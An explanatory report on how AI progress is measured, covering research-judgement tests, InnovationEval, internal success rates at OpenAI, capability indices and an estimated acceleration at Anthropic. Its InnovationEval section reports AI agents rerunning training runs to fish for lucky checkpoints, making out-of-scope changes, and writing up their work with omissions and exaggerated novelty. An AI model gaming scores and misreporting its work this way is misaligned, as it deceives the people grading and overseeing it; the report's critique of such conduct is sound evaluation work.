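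That is evidence against one way training on scorable tasks might improve judgement, but it doesn't rule out others. Three of the four best models on the test, GPT-5, o3-pro and o3, were reasoning models. They differ from earlier models in many ways besides thinking, so we can't tell from the ranking what made them better.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which an agent carries out a whole research project. The agent has to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers train a model further after it has learned from a large body of text. It starts with a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips, but has no internet access. Epoch AI compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which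 a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

The main result is a ratio:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

With an invented baseline of 50 and an SDPO score of 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

Epoch AI tested two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training down, and part of its higher score came from changes outside the scope of the task. Sol achieved 15% when only the changes within scope are counted and the methods are compared after similar elapsed time. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

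A program can score the trained models, but the project still calls for judgement. The agent has to decide which ideas to test with its limited computing time. When an experiment fails, it has to work out whether the idea was bad or the code was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. It had a score from each run, but it needed judgement to see that the idea was worth another attempt.

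People also had to read the work before they could trust the scores. Both Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Suppose SDPO's gain is 5 points and equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten reruns would then score about 1.5 points above a typical one, which would look like 30% of SDPO's gain. Developers who test many versions of a model on Arena benefit in the same way.

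Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were and described in detail mechanisms that had little effect. A grader who read only the write-ups could have overrated both projects. Grading by score alone would have rewarded the reruns.

The 15% does not measure judgement alone, because carrying out a known idea was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, which also showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, but it still did not match the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

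The human standard is high too, because SDPO is a published success and most research ideas don't work. With the same baseline and computing time, a typical human research team might also have achieved only a small part of SDPO's gain.

### A training task with quicker feedback

Models do much better on another task that involves improving how AI is trained. The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to modify a program so that it trains a small language model to a set quality in less time. METR uses a constrained version called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

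METR (2026) concluded in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic, which answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one of its researchers. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

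A program can score both the speedrun and InnovationEval, so automatic scoring cannot explain why models do so much better on the speedrun. The speedrun has a fixed goal, and the model being trained is small, so an agent can time a change and quickly see whether it helped. In InnovationEval, each useful experiment uses more of a limited budget and its result is harder to interpret. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways and Epoch AI ran InnovationEval on models older than Mythos 5.2.

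METR has also seen agents struggle when they have to set their own goals. On the open-ended research task where Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success, METR found that it also prioritised information poorly. For Mythos 5.1, METR used a task called Sunlight, in which the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

### What the gap might mean

One interpretation is that AI systems' judgement will stay weak. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument for this view, although its author does not share the view. According to this argument, research taste depends on feedback that can take years to arrive, and developers cannot replace that feedback with model graders, human preferences or simulated research. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) treats the weakness as almost independent of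 a model's overall capability, and argues against trying to fix it because it is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe.

If this is right, a new model that is much better at coding should score about the same as its predecessor on tests of judgement, unless its developer has worked on judgement directly. The LMCA results do not fit this prediction well, because Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores on judging arguments matched their general capabilities. METR's grades for evaluation designs also rose within a year. But both are early results from narrow tasks, and a model could learn to recognise a sound argument without learning to choose a good research question.

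Todd thinks models' judgement lags behind their coding and that training will close the gap. If he is right, scores on judgement should keep rising and reach today's coding standards months or years after coding did. Owen and Bye are also impressed by the pace of progress, and think recent models score far better on their kind of test than models from a year ago would have.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further. If poor judgement were a firm limit, it might have shown up as a bottleneck. However, the assessment measures progress partly with a capability index, which could rise through gains on scorable tasks even if research judgement did not improve.

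*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* offers a third explanation, that judgement is improving but not yet enough for anyone to find the output useful. It bases this on the 14-requirement experiment, in which partial credit rose for years before models could complete the task. The paper predicts that models' work will seem useless for a long time and then appear to improve suddenly. METR's evaluation-design results fit the first part of this prediction, since the grades rose while no design was useful.

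This explanation is compatible with a lag, because a lag concerns how quickly the ability improves, while a hidden improvement depends on where graders set the threshold. Fine-grained grades for several generations of models would help to distinguish both from a lasting weakness, because the grades should rise under either explanation but stay nearly flat if the weakness is lasting. Rising grades would not guarantee a later jump, however. Models might produce clearer and more complete research plans each year and still choose questions that aren't worth studying.

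Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark trends and real work is growing. To test a claim like this for judgement, evaluators would have to compare rates of improvement, because the gap in hours can grow even when the rates are equal. If models can do 16-hour coding tasks and 4-hour tasks that need judgement, and both lengths double every four months, the gap grows from 12 hours to 24 in four months, but models remain eight months behind on the judgement tasks.

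### Why a trend is hard to establish

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Much of the difficulty is the time people must spend grading. METR's January coding suite has 228 tasks, and running each six times gives 1,368 grades for one model with little human effort. If a researcher needed an hour to assess each evaluation design, the same number of grades would take about 34 weeks of full-time work. METR also had only ten business days of API access to Opus 5.5 before the model's release, and tested it on five tasks.

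When a benchmark has few tasks, its average score depends heavily on which tasks the evaluators chose. InnovationEval has so far compared agents with only one research paper. *InnovatorBench* has 20 AI research tasks, such as filtering training data and designing rewards. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* page lists results for seven models on seven research-competition tasks. If a model achieved 10% of the best human gain on six tasks and 80% on the seventh, its average would be 20%, but removing the seventh would lower it to 10%.

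Using small groups of graders can also make progress hard to measure, because some graders are stricter than others. Suppose graders' average marks on a five-point scale differ by about half a point for this reason. If three people grade this year's designs and three others graded last year's, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points from strictness alone. An improvement of half a point would be impossible to distinguish from a change of graders, however many designs they read. As with stories, having the same people grade old and new work together would remove most of this error.

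Coarse grades hide some changes and exaggerate others. If graders round to whole points, a rise from 2.4 to 2.6 appears as a full point, while a rise from 2.6 to 3.4 does not appear. The labels also have no unit, so although moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" is an improvement, nobody can say whether it is larger than a doubling of the time horizon. Two grades a year apart also cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because many curves pass through the same two points.

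InnovationEval uses a continuous score instead of coarse grades, but its tasks go out of date quickly. Once a model's training data includes the paper a task is based on, the test no longer shows whether the model could have made the discovery. This happened to the SDPO task before Epoch AI finished writing up its results. Each new generation of models therefore needs a task based on a newer paper, which may describe an easier or harder discovery. To compare two generations fairly, evaluators would also have to run the older model on the new task, which would take another 3,000 hours of computing time per attempt.

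## Measurements of AI on real work

Evaluators chose the tasks in every test described so far. AI companies can also observe how agents perform when employees use them for their own work. These tasks come with real context, such as half-explained requests and years of accumulated code, and the results have to meet real standards because the employees need them. But employees decide which tasks to hand over, so when an agent's success rate rises, the agent may have improved, or employees may be giving it different tasks.

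METR (2026) explained in July why benchmarks cannot determine how much AI speeds up AI research. Most have no human baseline, or have one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work, and many of their problems are unlike the work done at leading companies. An agent might do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve a training method that experts have already refined.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

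OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures its agents' success. An AI classifier labels each task a success or a failure based on evidence of how it turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person, and excludes those with uncertain outcomes. The data cover most use of coding agents in its research organisation, including by people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

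Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate considerably. If 32 of 100 tasks succeed, 38 fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Open-ended work is probably the hardest to classify, so the figures may mainly cover tasks with a definite end, as most benchmarks do.

OpenAI gave newer estimates on 18 November in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company updated its method for comparing March with October. The estimates count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

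| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon implied by these rates | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon implied by these rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates, treating tasks in the two ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the ranges' geometric midpoints). On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The odds of success grew more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve shallower.

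The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in completion rates because they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures do not necessarily contradict this, because they show how often agents finish alone. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that share also held for the tasks in the table, March's 13% would correspond to an overall success rate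 above 26%.

### What people ask for

Success also depends on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts the other 75% of these coding tasks as failures, although people may have helped agents finish some of them.

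A shift between these two kinds of work could change the average success rate without any change in the models. If monitoring made up half the tasks, the rate would be 52%, and if it made up 80%, the rate would be 68%. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' use of agents for monitoring had increased notably since January, which would tend to raise the average. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because two tasks that each take three hours can still be very different.

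OpenAI says its researchers have also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The same may be happening outside the company. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

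Part of that increase may come from people making more requests of every kind. If one request in 1,000 is that long, about 1% of people who make 10 requests will make one that long, compared with nearly 10% of people who make 100.

OpenAI's success rates are weak evidence of agents' research judgement, because high-level planning made up only a minimal share of their output in the September data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November post criticised the agents' judgement. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

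OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This shows how much researchers value the agents, but the question was hypothetical, and nobody measured how much less the teams would achieve without them.

Counts of activity are also hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds METR's estimate that AI has greatly sped up progress at Anthropic convincing. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong comment thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that agent use and lines of code rose steeply in OpenAI's data while experiments per researcher nearly levelled off, and treats this as evidence against the estimate. But the number of experiments also depends on how much computing hardware the researchers have, so it could level off even if agents made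 every other part of the work faster.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from benchmarks. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model released in the autumn of 2026. For the strongest models on 1 September, the 80% horizon inferred from benchmarks is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

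When Naam matches the models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The unmatched ratios are about four times as large because they compare the agents that a company's employees used with the strongest models anywhere. The time horizons projected in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, are 111 and 114 times the companies' internal figures.

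Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. The difference between 9 and 12 minutes is too small to rank the two companies, since a slightly different mix of tasks could reverse it.

According to Naam's post, critics object that the capability index behind the benchmark estimates may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the employees' requests may be impossible.

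The first objection matters because nobody measured the benchmark horizons directly. METR's tasks were too short to give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Naam's figures are instead converted from models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the conversion makes horizons twice as long as they should be, the ratio of 33 falls to about 17.

Comparing against METR's direct measurements is safer than extrapolating. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour on METR's tasks. That is about five times OpenAI's internal figure, even though OpenAI's researchers had newer models by the autumn. So some gap remains, but its size for current models is much less certain.

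Anthropic's position is harder to check because, as Naam complains, it has not published comparable data. The Rundown AI reports a different measure, published by Anthropic, which found that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, including tasks that nobody gave to Claude, so it can't be converted into a success rate or a horizon.

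### How much of the gap is real

The two sides of Naam's comparison may use different measures of human time. METR timed outsiders for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, while OpenAI's researchers usually know their own projects. If OpenAI's estimates assume that knowledge, and an outsider would need three times as long, a three-hour task on METR's scale would be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio from 33 to 11.

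Impossible requests could have an even larger effect. METR tries to remove broken or confusing tasks, but an employee may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall, which means odds of success of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a slope of two thirds, about what OpenAI's October figures imply, the agent can reach those odds only on tasks one eighth as long. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could complete 80% at any task length.

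Together, these two invented but fairly modest assumptions would account for a factor of 24, so a ratio of 33 doesn't require agents to be 33 times worse at the same work. To find out how much worse they are, someone would have to check a sample of the failed requests and estimate human times the same way on both sides.

Other differences reflect weaknesses in the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about one sixth as long when maintainers judged its work as when automated tests did, and researchers who have to build on an agent's code may be just as strict. Benchmarks also tend to use clear-cut tasks, as Naam notes. If employees' requests are vaguer, the shorter internal horizon correctly shows that agents are less useful at work than their benchmark results suggest.

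Human intervention makes the internal horizon harder to interpret. A researcher may correct an agent early to save time, even if the agent would eventually have found the mistake. Benchmarks give credit for slow recoveries that an employee would not wait for.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is based on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The horizons calculated from OpenAI's success rates show the same pattern between March and October. But the 50% horizon calculated from the same rates doubled in about five months, while horizons on METR's coding suites doubled in 89 to 109 days. The gap was probably growing on that measure too, but much more slowly.

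Harder requests could explain part of this slower growth. If agents' horizon on a fixed set of tasks doubled, but researchers responded by choosing tasks twice as difficult for AI as earlier tasks that took humans the same time, the internal horizon would not change. OpenAI's rising success rates show that harder requests have not cancelled out all the improvement, but the rates can't show how much improvement is missing from the data.

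### Trials with experienced developers

Randomised trials can compare work done with and without AI under otherwise similar conditions. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that models from early 2025 slowed these developers down. This was a demanding test because the developers needed little help understanding their own code. In a small comparison of automated tests with human review, METR (2025) noted that one of the projects, stdlib-js, contains 8 million lines. The agents' code in that comparison needed repairs, which suggests one way a tool can do well on a benchmark and still slow its users down.

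In its February 2026 update, METR found that newer models speed developers up materially, reversing the earlier slowdown, but it also concluded that the trial's method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work. Others took part but withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

If a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 12 with it, a saving of only 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks never entered the trial. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the speed-up in its raw data.

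Developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of productivity. If two tasks would each take two hours by hand, and a developer uses agents to do both in parallel in two hours, output doubles, but a trial that times each task separately would show no improvement. Measuring output over a whole week would capture the gain, but developers would then have to work entire weeks without AI for comparison.

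### Keeping real requests fixed

METR has been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts. The transcripts come from ordinary work, so nobody has to give up AI for a trial, but the requests in them still change from month to month.

Evaluators can save real requests and give them to later models, so that changes in what people ask for don't affect the comparison. The test that Hong and colleagues built from Epoch AI's regular tasks comes close to this. A company with OpenAI's records could go further and keep a random sample of requests from March, with the code and files as they were then. If October's agents completed more of these requests than March's agents had, under the same grading, a change in requests could not explain the improvement.

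Saved requests have their own drawbacks. Researchers won't be waiting for the results or answering questions halfway through, so graders would have to reconstruct what each person wanted. The sample would also become less typical as people began using agents for work they would not have considered delegating in March, so a company would need to add new requests regularly and run both old and new agents on them.

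## How the choice of tasks changes the estimated pace of progress

Researchers can compare two generations of agents fairly by giving them the same saved requests, but no fixed set of tasks stays useful for long. SWE-bench went from almost impossible to almost saturated in about three years. To follow progress over longer periods, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number estimated from its scores on them. How fast that number rises depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes.

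### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which applied the logistic curve to many benchmarks at once. A program estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

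Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. On the logistic curve, those scores put the model's capability 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new test's, so the new test is 20 points harder. If an earlier model scored 50% on the old test, its capability equals that test's difficulty. If a later model scored 73% on the new test, its capability is 10 points above the new test's difficulty. The later model is therefore 30 points ahead of the earlier one, even though the two models have no test in common.

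In practice the slopes are unknown too and the scores are noisy, so the links need many shared models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

The slopes matter because scores rise much more sharply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

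| Model's capability | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 10-point improvement on the index corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. In the index, this gap is treated as a difference between the benchmarks, but plotting the raw scores would make it look as if models were improving at puzzles more than twice as fast as at machine learning.

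The scores alone do not determine the scale. As with Arena's ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

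### The trend and the test for an acceleration

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 in November 2025, so the best score rose by about 20 points in a year. That is faster than the trend, but it compares only two models, and Epoch AI's estimates shift slightly whenever it adds new scores.

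When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months.

Epoch AI tests whether progress has sped up by looking for a bend in the line through the leading models' scores. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the bend in April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024.

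A line that can bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted later results. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date, measured their errors over the following six months, then added another result and repeated the process. It also filled in values between releases, because developers who release models more often could otherwise appear to be improving faster.

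Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, were the best predictor for three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their line started higher and was two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

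### Which tasks feed the index

Epoch AI cautions that all three measures on which progress accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models. It thinks progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

WeirdML complicates this explanation because a program scores it too, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, automatic scoring is not enough for fast progress, and developers also have to train on similar tasks. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

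The ECI's method also excludes some judged work. Every benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out ratings that have no maximum, such as Arena's. This excludes the largest record of how people rate AI fiction. A win rate against professionals, like GDPval's, would meet the requirement. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but lists none for writing or research judgement.

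Suppose, for illustration, that models' ability at scorable tasks rises 16 points a year and their ability at judged tasks rises 8, both starting from 100. An index that weighted them equally would rise 12 points a year, while one that gave scorable tasks 90% of the weight would rise 15.2. Both rates are correct, but they measure progress on different mixes of tasks.

Changing the mix of tasks can also make progress appear to accelerate. If the index starts with equal weights and moves to 90% scorable tasks during the third year, it gains 12 points in each of the first two years and 21.6 in the third, even though neither ability has improved faster. Part of the larger gain comes from giving more weight to the ability in which models were already ahead. The ECI does not use fixed weights like these, but new benchmarks can shift its emphasis in a similar way.

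### Comparing the pace on different kinds of work

Estimating the pace of progress separately for each kind of task is the most direct way to see how much the choice of tasks matters. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* did this for nine benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming and the use of ordinary computer programs. The median doubling time was about four months, ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. At those rates, the time horizon after a year is about 28 times as long on the fastest benchmark, 8 times as long at the median, and 1.6 times as long on the slowest.

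The horizons themselves differed even more than their growth rates. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. A large gap between two kinds of work is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving slowly at one of them. However, almost all the benchmarks had fixed answers or automatic checks, so the study compared progress across subjects but not across ways of grading.

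In its original time-horizon paper, METR compared tidy and messy tasks by rating its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, such as irreversible mistakes and conditions that change while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rates rose about as quickly as on the tidier ones. Even the messier half was fairly tidy, however. The average task had about three of the 16 features, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. A program scored these tasks, so the result does not cover work whose quality somebody has to judge.

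Comparisons that involve human graders have been inconclusive. The odds of success grew somewhat more slowly on the Remote Labor Index than on SWE-bench Pro, and maintainers' acceptance of code rose more slowly than test scores, but chance could explain either difference.

Another approach is to estimate several abilities for each model. Ho and colleagues found signs that one number is too few. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, while on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. With two abilities, C₁ and C₂, the formula becomes

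score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights that a benchmark places on each ability and d is the bar that the weighted sum has to clear. A strength in one ability can then make up for a weakness in the other.

In the summer of 2026, researchers used public benchmark scores to estimate four underlying abilities of AI models. The Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro both depended mainly on the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. People grade the Remote Labor Index and programs grade SWE-bench Pro, so in this case the kind of work seems to matter more than the kind of grader. Progress on that ability also appeared to be speeding up. But the scores were too sparse to determine four abilities, and the fit gave a stable result only after the researchers added assumptions, including that a new release usually improves on its predecessor.

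An attempt to explain models' uneven abilities by simple properties of the tasks produced a null result. For now, evaluators can't tell from a description of an unmeasured kind of work how quickly models are improving at it.

### The estimated acceleration at Anthropic

The most discussed recent estimate of pace, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a single company and draws on more than eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

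The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The test for acceleration divides the slope of the line after a chosen date by the slope before it.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
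| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

Other reasonable analyses give a wider range of estimates than the confidence interval. The interval accounts for the scatter of results around the line, but not for decisions about which models to include and where to break the line. One such decision is whether to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that public models alone could be read as showing steady growth apart from one jump, with the Mythos model. Newer internal models make that reading harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

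METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it carries over to more complex work. Outsiders can't check the mix of tasks because most of the benchmarks are private, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

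The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only a fifth without that assistance. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale training in reasoning may be the cause instead. OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's pace roughly doubled once. OpenAI's acceleration coincided with this training, long before agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

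Both explanations fit a line that bends once, but they lead to different forecasts. A boost from a new training method might happen only once, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve. The index cannot show which explanation is right because it records the results of training, not how developers achieved them.

### When prediction and benchmarks disagree

Developers can also measure progress by a model's pretraining loss, which needs no graders or test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% has a loss of 0.51. The average loss over many tokens, also called log-perplexity,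 has no limit that models soon reach.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the acceleration could be from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend.

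Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, which comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, shows a break at that time. This does not contradict the estimate for Anthropic, which covers one developer, includes unreleased models and tests for a break in October 2025.

On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer before answering. Benchmark scores can rise because a model predicts better or because it uses extra tokens better, but loss measures only prediction. Suppose better use of extra tokens once added 12 of the 14 points the index gained each year, and better prediction added two. If they now add four and ten, loss will fall much faster while the index keeps rising at the same rate.

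METR describes this as a hypothesis, but an earlier episode suggests that the two measures can diverge. According to Techkoll, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models on the ECI and other measures but hardly changed their loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this is because pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Anyone who followed only loss would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models, just as a change in pretraining may now be going unnoticed by people who follow only the index.

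The break in OpenAI's loss may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of research at once. Anthropic's loss fits this account fairly well. It also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less pronounced, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

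### How task choice alters the measured rate

Some differences in pace between tasks are real, because models improve faster at whatever developers train them to do, and developers can most easily train them on work that a program can check. An index made of such tasks correctly measures fast progress on them, and people are wrong only when they apply its rate to other work.

Other differences come from the selection of tasks. Benchmark developers want problems that current models fail, because easier ones would soon be useless. Suppose a developer tests 100 problems on the best model, which has a 30% chance of solving each one, and keeps the 70 or so that it fails. The model's score on the new benchmark is then 0%, but if it tried those problems again, it would solve about 30% of them by chance. A successor that was no better would also score about 30%, which would look like a large improvement.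 Scoring the old model on new attempts would remove this error.

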